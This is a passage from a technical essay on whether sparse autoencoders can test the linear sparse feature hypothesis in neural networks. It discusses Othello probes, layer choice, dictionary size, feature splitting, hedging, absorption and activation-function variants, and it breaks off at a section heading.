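The episode could still be used to justify relabelling the target feature after every failed test. Some feature is always linearly represented, because each neuron's activity is itself a linear function of the layer's activations. Nanda and colleagues raise a related worry. If a neuron's activity were the square of the distance between two objects, one could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law of gravity. The mine/yours labels avoid the trivial case because they come from the rules of the game and because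 the intervention shows that the network uses them. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) want researchers to specify the feature, model, layer and data in any claim of linearity.

Even the successful labels, one for each of the 192 combinations of square and state, may not be the most basic description of how the model represents the board. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) trained a probe that learns one vector for each square and one for each state, and combines them by multiplication. It reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% as many weights as the separate linear probes, and they could reconstruct the linear probes' directions from it. The 192 directions exist, but they appear to be projections of a more compact code. An SAE cannot express that code because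 it treats every direction as unrelated to the others.

The choice of target has directly affected SAE results too. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* recounts an earlier attempt to find, for each of the 192 square states, a single latent that fires if and only if the state holds. It succeeded for 33 of them. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, use a looser criterion. A latent counts as evidence for a square's state if the state holds at least 95% of the time when the latent fires, even if the latent misses many other cases of that state. A latent for a common arrangement of several discs fails the first criterion, but under the second it helps to reconstruct several squares. Karvonen and colleagues admit that their measures depend on researchers' preconceptions, and that other ways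 of reconstructing the board could give qualitatively different results.

### The layer and the site

Within a layer, researchers can train an SAE on the residual stream, on what the attention block adds to it, or on what the MLP block adds. These sites contain different information. In the Othello network, a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first attention block and 98.9% after it, before any MLP had run. Attention supplies this feature by passing on which moves the players have made, so an SAE trained only on MLP outputs could miss it.

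Features also change with depth. According to *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025), the early layers of the Othello network represent fixed properties such as the edges of the board, and deeper layers represent the changing discs. Sparsity can vary too. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that in dictionaries for the higher MLP layers of a 128-dimensional Othello model, the average number of active latents sometimes came close to 128. Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries for a 512-dimensional layer of a language model typically had 10 to 20. When almost as many latents are active as there are dimensions, it is hardly true that few features are active. The sparsity claim could thus hold at one layer and fail at another, unless the SAE itself caused the high count.

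Researchers commonly choose a layer where linear probes do well. Karvonen and colleagues trained their SAEs after the sixth layer for this reason, and Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, read the same Othello network after layer 5. This is sensible because a good probe score shows that the concept is present in linear form, so a failure to find it counts more heavily against the SAE. But from the middle of the network onwards, the mine/yours probes score between 99% and 99.6% at every layer, so the scores barely help to choose among those layers. They also don't show that the concept is sparse there, or that it is prominent enough for an SAE to learn a latent for it.

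Cao and colleagues tried to detect illegal moves from the distance between successive activations. Their score is the probability that a random illegal move ranks above a random legal one, so 0.5 is chance. The raw activations scored about 0.68, and the best of eight types of SAE scored about 0.75. Only some of the other types improved on the raw activations. All eight used activations from layer 5, so the comparison doesn't show whether the weaker ones would have done better at another layer.

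### Theory for the last layer, evidence from the middle

There is a mathematical argument for expecting linear features, but it applies to a layer that SAE researchers seldom use. At the end of a language model, the probability of each possible next token y depends on the dot product of the final activation x with a fixed vector u for that token:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(x · u_y)

For two tokens such as "king" and "queen", the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is therefore

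log [P(king | x) / P(queen | x)] = x · (u_king − u_queen)

The right-hand side depends linearly on the component of x along one direction. If the same kind of difference separates many pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", that direction is a natural candidate for a gender feature. Theorists have built more general results on this formula. The formula no longer applies at an earlier layer, because nonlinear attention and MLP blocks come between x and the prediction.

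The survey by Lee and colleagues compares these derivations with the experiments and finds a mismatch. Experimenters report the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Probing and steering for sentiment and political perspective work best there and get worse towards the end. A study of six behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, found that layer 15 of 28 was the most effective. Representations of place and time stop improving about halfway through the network. By contrast, researchers found nonlinear representations most often in the last layers. There are proposed reasons why middle layers give better representations in general, but Lee and colleagues consider it an open problem why linear ones should be more common there.

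The mismatch affects how much a failed test counts against the hypothesis. The experiments support Templeton and colleagues' choice of the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, but the theorems do not. If an SAE finds nothing in a middle layer, the result contradicts a pattern in earlier experiments but not the theorems. A failure in the last layer would be hardest to reconcile with the theory, although the theory concerns concepts that distinguish possible next tokens and does not address whether features are sparse.

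### Features that extend over several layers

Choosing a single layer assumes that each feature is complete at some layer. Templeton and colleagues doubt this, because they believe that many features in large models are in cross-layer superposition, meaning that several layers each contribute part of a feature, and parts of different features overlap within a layer. Training optimizes a network's final output, so it may not matter much which layer computes each part.

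Take three features with strengths a, b and c. One block adds a + b to the residual stream along a direction e₁, and the next block adds a + c along a perpendicular direction e₂. The sum of the two contributions is

(a + b)e₁ + (a + c)e₂ = a(e₁ + e₂) + be₁ + ce₂

The first feature has its own direction, e₁ + e₂, in the residual stream after both blocks, and an SAE trained there could learn it as long as the other two features rarely occur together. But an SAE trained on the first block's output can only learn a latent that fires for both the first and second features, and one trained on the second block's output can only learn a latent that fires for both the first and third. Either of these experiments would suggest that the first feature has no direction of its own.

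Templeton and colleagues gave this as a further reason for using the residual stream. Using it only partly solves the problem, because the input to an SAE in the middle of a network does not include what later blocks add. A null result at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a feature. Null results in the residual stream at every layer would be stronger evidence, since the feature should be complete after the last block that contributes to it, unless intervening blocks have overwritten its earlier parts.

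Interventions at a single layer have a similar weakness. Nanda and colleagues had to edit enough layers before the Othello network's predictions changed. Li and colleagues edited five layers in succession, and in one example the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its old colour. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network still has access to information from earlier layers, or that it repairs its own computation. Either could make an edit at one layer fail even if the direction was correct, without any cross-layer superposition.

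### Two kinds of training text

The *network's* training text affects which features it has. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello network on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 championship games. Nonlinear probes for the board got at least 9.4% of squares wrong in this network, against 1.7% in the one trained on random games. Cao and colleagues cite a later finding that a network trained on championship games may predict a move after one opening but not after another that leads to the same board. If an SAE found no clean board features in such a network, the network might not have any.

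Language models show a comparable effect. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes work which found that relations between a subject and an object, such as a country and its capital, tended to be linear when the pairs often appeared together in the training data, but not when they rarely did. The relation between companies and their chief executives was not linear, although the models had learned it well. A researcher who tested only capitals would therefore reach a different conclusion from one who tested only chief executives.

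Researchers also choose the text on which they train the *SAE*. It often comes from the web and may differ from the text on which they later evaluate the SAE, which is why Google DeepMind retrained some of its SAEs on chat data. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) measured how this choice affects stability. They trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values, matched the latents of one to those of the other, and calculated the share of matches with a cosine similarity (the dot product of two directions of length one) of at least 0.7. They expected the SAEs to agree more when trained on text the model had generated than on text unlike the model's training data.

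For the language model Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents matched with the model's own text, about 22% with each of two collections of instructions, and 13% with a third, FLAN. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B, about 71% matched with the model's own text and with each of the first two collections, and 61% with FLAN. Instruction text therefore clearly lowered the share of matches in the larger model, while in the smaller one only FLAN had much effect.

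The expected advantage of training on the model's own text disappeared when the comparison was with ordinary web text. In four of five models, SAEs trained on either of two web collections were more stable than those trained on the model's own text. In the fifth, GPT-2, this was true of only one of the collections. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned. The differences between texts were also small compared with those between models. The share of matching latents ranged from about 54% for GPT-2 to 10% for the largest Llama model. Cho and colleagues also mention in passing that SAEs were more stable at layer 16 than at layer 8.

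Stability is an indirect measure, because two SAEs can learn the same latent even if it corresponds to no feature of the network. Cho and colleagues therefore also counted "fake features", latents that fired on more than 10% of randomly generated token sequences. SAEs trained on the model's own text had a lower share of fake features in five of seven models. The stability scores thus give little support for blaming a failed test on ordinary web text, and the fake feature counts give somewhat more. Blaming the training text is more plausible for an SAE trained on a narrow collection such as FLAN, and retraining the SAE on broader text would test that explanation.

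## The size of the dictionary

Nobody knows how many features a language model has, so researchers don't know the correct dictionary size. An SAE may lack a latent for some concept because its dictionary is too small, or split the concept across several latents because its dictionary is too large. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical image segmentation, uses both explanations for one experiment. It compares expansion factors (the dictionary size as a multiple of the layer's dimensions) of 8, 16 and 32, and chooses 16. It attributes the broad latents of the smallest dictionary to limited capacity, and the fragmented and dead latents of the largest to excess capacity. This is a reasonable way to choose a setting, but researchers who are free to use either explanation can excuse almost any failed test.

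### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues noticed that a latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one, which they called feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger one had three, for letters in base64, digits in base64 and base64 that encodes ordinary text.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, argues that an SAE with an L1 penalty splits a general base64 feature into the three narrow ones even when the network has the general feature, so splitting is not evidence that the network has only the narrow ones. To see why, suppose the network has a direction p for base64 and directions c₁, c₂ and c₃ for the three kinds, all of length one and mutually perpendicular. Every base64 input activates p and one of the c's, each with strength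 1.

The true description needs four latents. Two are active on each input, so the penalty is 2λ. But three latents along p + c₁, p + c₂ and p + c₃ reconstruct the same activations perfectly. Each sum has length √2, so one latent is active on each input with strength √2, and the penalty is about 1.41λ. This split description has fewer latents and a lower penalty, but no latent for base64 in general, although the network has that feature by construction.

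Dorrell proves more generally that in a dictionary that minimises the usual loss, no latent fires only when another latent is active. Such a dictionary cannot have separate latents for a broad feature and a narrower one inside it. The proof concerns the ideal solution and ignores the limits of a one-step encoder. Dorrell also finds that widening a dictionary refines its latents until each set of activations that point the same way has its own latent. The analysis allows about N²/2 latents for N activations, far more than any real SAE has, but the result means that minimising the loss gives no reason to stop at the true number of features. Shi and colleagues describe a distribution on which a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

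One possible check that a dictionary is large enough is to enlarge it until the number of features it finds stops growing. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports this test on networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a task whose structure limits how many meaningful features there can be. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or somewhat more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the size of the layer. With a coefficient of 0.01 it kept growing, and with 10 the SAE suppressed the features entirely. A plateau is evidence that the dictionary is large enough only if the coefficient is suitable. In a language model, where the number of features has no known limit, choosing the coefficient because it produces a plateau would be circular.

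### Is there a right size?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs of every adequate size find the same features, which would let researchers simply train a large one. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and also used two public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

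To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. A latent that improved the reconstruction carried information the smaller SAE had missed, while one that worsened it duplicated something already there. Most of the latents that improved the reconstruction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller SAE. In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents fell below that threshold when compared with the smallest. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE had no counterpart, and its reconstruction error rose from 2.70 to 3.29 on inputs where that latent was active. The larger SAE's error rose by only half as much. Small dictionaries therefore do miss some information, as someone defending the hypothesis after a failed test would claim.

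A large dictionary can learn combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six latents, two of which fire for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, so that only one fires at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, although the network has six features.

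To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into several latents, including ones for scientists, famous people, Germany and astronomy. A language model given descriptions of the parts picked the original latent out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

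The evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence against atomicity. The meta-SAE left 45% of the variance in the directions unexplained, and a network could also store Einstein as a separate feature whose direction happens to lie near those for scientists and Germany. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size is likely to find canonical units, though they don't claim that such units do not exist, and that researchers should choose a size to suit their task. That is good advice for using SAEs, but someone testing the hypothesis still has no dictionary size at which a failure would count against it.

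### Feature hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that a dictionary that is too small often distorts the features it learns, although it could in principle learn some features correctly and omit the rest. They trained an SAE with a single latent on artificial activations containing two perpendicular features, and varied how the features occurred together.

| Relation between the features | Chance of the second feature when the first is active / inactive | What the latent learned |
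|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 / 0.2 | the first feature alone |
| Second occurs only with the first | 0.2 / 0 | the first plus part of the second |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 / 0.1 | a mixture under a weak L1 penalty, the first alone under a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 / 0.2 | the first minus part of the second |

They named the mixing "hedging". A stronger penalty did not prevent it in the second and fourth cases. Its cause is the reconstruction error, as another of their examples makes clear. Let the first feature occur alone on 30% of inputs and with the second on 10%. If the latent's direction tilts by an angle θ from the first feature towards the second, then without a sparsity penalty the average squared error is

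0.5 − 0.3 cos²θ − 0.1 (cos θ + sin θ)²

The error is 0.10 at θ = 0, where the latent represents the first feature exactly and ignores the second. It reaches its minimum of 0.07 at about 17 degrees, where the latent represents both features slightly inaccurately. An SAE with two latents learned both correlated features correctly, so in those cases hedging occurred because the dictionary was too small.

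Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and training it further. If the old latents' directions had included parts of features that the new latents then learned, the old directions should lose those parts. They compared the change in the old directions with the change when the same SAE was trained further without new latents, and subtracted the overlap expected with 64 random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the effect was largest for dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It shrank with size but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest dictionary they could train. In one case, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took most from an existing latent for an HTML attribute that links to style sheets, which is consistent with hedging.

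Random directions are a lenient comparison, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and any change during training will tend to follow those high-variance directions. So part of the measured effect may not be hedging. The decline in the effect with dictionary size is harder to explain this way.

Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is one reason SAEs perform worse than linear probes. This defence of the hypothesis can be tested, because it predicts that the affected latents should become purer in a wider SAE. But widening an SAE also aggravates absorption, in which a general latent fails to fire on cases that a more specific latent covers. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries of several sizes together, reduce absorption, but their small inner dictionaries hedge more. If Chanin and colleagues are right that real dictionaries are almost certainly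 too small and nearly all features are correlated, hedging could be used to excuse poor results from any published SAE.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try to turn the dependence on size into a prediction. Their starting point, which they call a postulate, is a strict version of the linear sparse feature hypothesis, with no offset and no error term. There are M directions in all, and at most K of them are active on any input, with positive strengths. The directions must also be sufficiently distinct. If A is the matrix of directions, there has to be a constant γ above zero such that

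‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every list of coefficients v with at most 2K nonzero entries. This guarantees that two different sets of K strengths never produce the same activation. The three directions in the plane from the first section satisfy the condition for K = 1 but not for K = 2, because adding all three gives zero.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which the dictionary is unique. Suppose a rival dictionary also describes every activation exactly. It must be the original dictionary with the directions renumbered if it has the same M and K, if it needs fewer than K active directions, or if it has fewer than M directions and uses fewer than 2K at a time. A smaller exact dictionary must therefore use at least 2K directions on some inputs. Peng and colleagues prove this by linking each true direction to the rival directions that it is made of. If the rival uses fewer than 2K at a time,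 each true direction can be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival must have at least M. They call the directions in this unique set atoms.

The theorem requires the features to be "rich", meaning that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths too varied to fit into finitely many lower-dimensional slices of the space. The coloured shapes violate this condition because blue and red never occur together and the strengths never vary. This is why nine combinations, with only one active at a time, can replace the six features. No finite collection of texts is strictly rich if K is above one, because finitely many points lie on finitely many lines. The condition is therefore an idealisation, and how closely language satisfies it is an open question.

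### The recovery condition

The second theorem, the "recovery principle", is about dictionaries with too few latents, which is the situation everyone expects in practice. Call the share of inputs on which an atom is active its prevalence, and number the atoms from the most to the least prevalent. A dictionary of size m has room for the first m at most. The tail mass is the total prevalence of the others:

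T(m) = p_(m+1) + p_(m+2) + … + p_M

An SAE that uses the correct K, and whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, then recovers atom i whenever

p_i ≥ C · T(m)

for some constant C that does not depend on m or M. The theorem assumes that every atom sometimes occurs without any given other atom. As m grows, the tail shrinks and more atoms pass the threshold, in order of prevalence. Small dictionaries should thus contain common atoms that all larger ones keep.

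Peng and colleagues derive three predictions. Many latents in a small SAE should have matches in all larger ones (P1). SAEs trained on different texts should share many latents, those for atoms prevalent in both texts (P2). A sufficiently large SAE should recover both a broad parent feature and its narrower children (P3). They prove a separate theorem for P3, about families of one parent and two children. It guarantees latents that fire on the right inputs, but does not guarantee that their directions are exactly right.

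P3 implies that a parent feature lost to splitting should return in a larger dictionary, whereas Dorrell's result implies that it should stay lost. The two are compatible because Dorrell assumes an L1 penalty, while Peng and colleagues fix the number of active latents and do not penalize their strength. An L1-trained SAE that never regained its parent features would therefore not refute the atomic theory.

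### The experiments

Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on gemini-embedding-2, which has 3,072 dimensions, and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which has 4,096. These embedding models turn a text into a single vector. They trained SAEs on about 90 million such vectors, repeatedly doubling the dictionary size from 512 to 131,072. Each SAE kept a fixed number k of latents active, with k set to 32 for dictionary sizes up to 4,096, 64 for sizes up to 32,768 and 128 for the two largest.

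For P1, a latent counted as persistent if its direction had a one-to-one match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of latents persisted for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. Comparing the latents' activity instead of their directions gave 59.7% and 66.4%. A larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's latents while adding others, so these results are consistent with Leask and colleagues' finding that larger SAEs contain many new latents.

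For P2, they compared SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on five sets of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched. For principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. Eight of the ten pairs of text sets had some data in common, which may have raised the match rates, but PCA's rates were low despite the same overlap.

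For P3, they looked for latents that detect words by their first letter or first two letters, cities by country or continent, and species by taxonomic group. They chose the best single latent for each category on one half of the data and scored it on the other half. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at one of the two largest dictionary sizes. For the geography test, they embedded questions such as "what continent is [city] in" because no SAE of any size detected continents reliably from the city's name alone.

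### What the theory rules out

The theory predicts "many" matches but gives no minimum, so it did not predict the seemingly impressive persistence figure of about 70%. The number of atoms the theorem guarantees depends on C, which depends on K, γ, how varied the features' strengths are and other quantities that nobody has measured in an embedding model.

Suppose that prevalence falls with the square of an atom's rank, so that the hundredth atom is a ten-thousandth as common as the first. The tail mass is then roughly proportional to 1/m, and the theorem guarantees the first √(m/C) atoms. In a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, that is 64 atoms (1.6%) if C = 1 and six if C = 100. In a dictionary of 131,072 atoms, the guaranteed share is below 0.3% even if C = 1.

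Working through the proof for K = 32, the lowest k in the experiments, gives a much worse constant, with C above 10³⁰⁰⁰. Since no prevalence exceeds 1, the guarantee then applies only if the atoms left out of the dictionary practically never occur. A better proof might need a far smaller constant, and Peng and colleagues report simulations in which SAEs recover many more atoms than the bound requires. But the current theorem would have been compatible with a persistence of 5%, or of zero.

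A vague prediction can still support a theory if rival theories predict the opposite. The comparison with PCA is weaker evidence than it seems, because PCA is a different method and doesn't show how an SAE would behave on a network without atomic features. An SAE might find stable latents there too. In the largest Gemini dictionary, the top examples listed for one latent are five near-copies of a sentence from nutrition labels. A cluster of repeated text like this could produce a matching latent in many dictionaries whether or not the model has an atomic feature for it.

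The theory is more specific about which latents should persist, predicting that they will be the prevalent ones. Peng and colleagues confirmed this for dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more. A randomly chosen persistent latent was more prevalent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% of the time for Gemini and 82% to 92% of the time for Nemotron. The link was weaker in the smallest dictionaries. This is better evidence than the 70% figure, but a rival theory could predict it too, since an SAE is trained on more examples of a common pattern and should learn it more consistently.

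### What counts as appropriate sparsity

The predictions also require "appropriate" sparsity. In the theorem, this means that an SAE of any size should have K active latents, where K is the true sparsity. Nobody knows K, and in the main experiments k rose from 32 to 128 with dictionary size, so most of those SAEs must have had the wrong k.

The change in k matters most for P3. Peng and colleagues describe how a parent feature should disappear and return as the dictionary grows, using the example of a pet feature whose children are dog and cat. An SAE with only one latent available for these features learns a mixture that fires for all pets. With two latents, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no latent fires for pets in general. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately. But if only a few latents can be active at once, an SAE with enough latents may still learn the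 two combinations, because each represents two features with one active latent.

They found this pattern for words beginning with "a". In the 512-latent Gemini dictionary, the best latent for the letter fired on 96% of words beginning with "ab". In the 2,048-latent dictionary, the best latent for "a" fired on only 24% of them, and a separate "ab" latent covered 87%. The general "a" latent returned in the largest dictionary. However, the dip disappeared when they raised k, the number of active latents allowed, in the smaller dictionaries to match the largest. They infer that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, the general latent returned because k was higher, and they have lost the best example of their most surprising prediction, that a larger dictionary brings back a lost parent latent.

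The paper's claim that latents for related features become less alike in larger dictionaries has the same weakness. The median cosine similarity between latents for different "a" prefixes fell from 0.144 at size 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072, but k also doubled between those sizes, so the drop may not be due to dictionary size alone.

Matching the sparsity had a different effect on P1. For each model, Peng and colleagues retrained three of the smaller dictionaries with k = 128 and compared them with the same larger ones as before.

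| Model | Size | Original k | Persistent latents, original k | Persistent latents, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 512 | 32 | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Gemini | 4,096 | 32 | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| Gemini | 32,768 | 64 | 48.5% | 39.3% |
| Nemotron | 512 | 32 | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| Nemotron | 4,096 | 32 | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| Nemotron | 32,768 | 64 | 38.9% | 41.5% |

Persistence fell in five of the six cases, so the setting that removed the dip in parent features also made the dictionaries less stable. By contrast, a different random seed changed the Gemini figures by at most two percentage points. Peng and colleagues take the lower persistence as a sign that increasing k with dictionary size is reasonable, but their theorem requires the same K throughout. A researcher who could choose k after seeing the results could improve whichever prediction was doing badly.

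Peng and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say that the theorem's guarantees are fairly weak, that the theorem requires exactly the right sparsity, and that it is important to know when sparsity is correct. They present the account of splitting as illustrative and suggest testing the predictions on other representations, such as residual streams.

The SAEs of Leask and colleagues would be good candidates for a first test. All eight GPT-2 dictionaries had between 35 and 44 latents active on average, although the largest was 128 times the size of the smallest. On the atomic theory, the Einstein latent could be a combination that the SAE learned because it had too few active latents to represent the parts separately. Retraining the 49,152-latent dictionary with more active latents should then split it into those parts. If it stayed whole, a defender could ask for even more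 active latents or a larger dictionary, so the result would count against the theory only if its defenders had stated, before the retraining began, the largest values of both that they would ask for.

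## The sparsity penalty and the activation function

An SAE can learn wrong features even when the hypothesis is true, the layer is right and the dictionary is large enough, because its training loss may be lower for wrong features than for the true ones. The L1 penalty makes latents fire too weakly, and it is lower when they merge features. Since 2024 researchers have proposed several replacements for the penalty and for the ReLU used with it. Most of them improved reconstruction, but an SAE can also reconstruct activations better by learning worse features.

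### Shrinkage

Take an SAE with a single latent whose direction is exactly right, and an input on which the feature has strength x. If the latent gives it a strength f of zero or more, the loss is

(x − f)² + λf

The derivative with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, and setting it to zero gives

f = x − λ/2

for x above λ/2. For any smaller x, the best f is zero. With λ = 1, the SAE rebuilds a feature of strength 1 as 0.5, an example from Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Statisticians know the same effect from the Lasso, a regression method with the same penalty.

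Shrinkage can distort a test in two ways. The SAE subtracts λ/2 from every feature's strength, so weak features lose proportionally more, and those below λ/2 seem to be absent. Shrinkage also raises the reconstruction error, even when every direction is correct. If k perpendicular features are active, each stronger than λ/2, shrinkage alone adds kλ²/4 to the squared error.

### Absorption

Suppose that a network represents "starts with S" along a direction p and the word "short" along a perpendicular direction q, both of length one. The token "short" activates both with strength 1, so its activation is p + q. As in the base64 example of feature splitting, merging reduces the penalty, here from 2λ for two separate latents to √2 times λ, or about 1.41λ, for a single latent along p + q.

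Unlike in feature splitting, the dictionary keeps its general latent, here the one for "starts with S", which fires on other words beginning with S but not on "short". A one-step encoder can easily produce this pattern. With weights p − q, the latent's reading is 1 when p occurs alone and 0 when p and q occur together.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this effect and demonstrated it on artificial activations. They used four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the first latent stopped firing on inputs that had both, and the second latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. This happened even though the features were linear and sparse and the SAE had the right number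 of latents.

Absorption differs from hedging, the mixing that occurs when a dictionary is too small. Chanin and colleagues found that in hedging, the foreign feature appears in a latent's encoder and decoder to about the same degree. In absorption, the encoder and decoder don't match, because the merged latent detects only "short" but adds both features to the reconstruction.

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues tested how well hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B identified the first letters of words. No SAE matched a linear probe. One latent identified words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of detections that are correct, with recall, the share of cases detected.) This latent did not fire on "short", but a latent for that specific word did. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the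 probe's, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

Switching off the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. The effect disappeared when the probe's direction was removed from the latent first. This was a progressive repair in Lakatos's terms, because the explanation for the SAE's poor score implied that the missing information would be in a particular latent, and the intervention showed that it was.

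It is less clear how much of the gap between SAEs and probes is due to absorption. The researchers counted a miss as absorption only if a single latent clearly took over, using thresholds they chose by inspecting examples. They consider their count an underestimate. The count rose with both sparsity and dictionary size.

### Replacements for the L1 penalty

Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed Gated SAEs in April 2024 to correct shrinkage. They point out that an encoder detects which features are active and estimates how strong they are, and that only detection needs a sparsity penalty. A Gated SAE therefore computes two values for each latent, a gate value that determines whether the latent fires and another that determines how strongly, and applies the penalty only to the gate value.

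To test whether Gated SAEs avoid shrinkage, the researchers measured the size of each SAE's reconstructions relative to the size they should have been. This ratio was about 1 for Gated SAEs, meaning no shrinkage. For L1 SAEs it was below 1, and it fell further as λ increased. Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active latents as L1 SAEs for a comparable reconstruction.

However, shrinkage was not the main reason the old SAEs scored worse. In a control experiment, the researchers froze the directions of an L1 SAE and retrained only the scale and offset of its strengths. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap, so most of the improvement must have come from better directions. Human raters who judged 342 latents without knowing which SAE they came from slightly favoured the Gated ones, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.06).

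Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (June 2024). Their TopK SAEs keep the k largest readings on each input, set the others to zero, and train on the reconstruction error. Without the penalty, nothing pulls the strengths towards zero, and researchers can set L0 directly instead of adjusting λ to reach the L0 they want. At equal sparsity, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs and about as well as Gated ones.

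The OpenAI team also compared the SAEs on measures other than reconstruction. On 61 classification tasks, the best single latent generally did better in TopK SAEs than in ReLU SAEs. Simple text patterns also captured a larger share of the inputs that activated TopK latents than of those that activated ReLU latents, with only slightly lower precision. This fits the team's view that many weak activations in ReLU SAEs are spurious. But TopK introduced a defect of its own. As *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains, a latent that is never among the k largest receives no gradient and dies, unless an extra loss term revives it.

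In July 2024, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which give each latent its own threshold. Suppose a latent's reading is 1 when its feature is present and 0.3 when the feature is absent but other features interfere. A ReLU outputs both values unchanged, so it falsely detects the feature in the second case. Lowering the offset by 0.3 stops this false detection but reduces the correct reading to 0.7. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 keeps the 1 and sets the 0.3 to 0.

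The penalty in a JumpReLU SAE is proportional to the number of active latents, regardless of how strongly they activate. This count gives no useful gradient for a single input, but its average over many inputs changes smoothly as a threshold moves. Training uses an estimate of that slope, computed from pre-activations close to the threshold.

On Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs at equal sparsity. Interpretability was similar for all three. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs produced more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents tended to be harder to interpret, but they made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary. JumpReLU therefore improved reconstruction as intended, but the results did not confirm a prediction about the network's features.

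BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda introduced in December 2024, relaxes TopK's requirement that every input have k active latents. Suppose k is 2, one input has the readings 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, and another has 0.4, 0.1 and 0. TopK keeps the two largest readings for each input. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of all six, so the first input has three active latents and the second has one. If the method works as intended, inputs with more features should receive more latents.

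Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption. The smallest of their nested dictionaries has to reconstruct activations by itself. If it has a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short", the "starts with S" latent has to fire on "short" or the reconstruction error increases. This does reduce absorption, but Chanin and colleagues found that it also increases hedging.

Penalizing the number of active latents (L0) instead of the sum of their activations (L1) could not have eliminated absorption, because merging latents reduces L0 even more. Merging "short" with "starts with S" reduces the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41, or 29%, and the L0 penalty from 2 to 1, or 50%. In TopK, merging frees one of the k places for another latent. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every type of sparse autoencoder they tested: L1, TopK and JumpReLU.

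### What a wrong L0 does to the features

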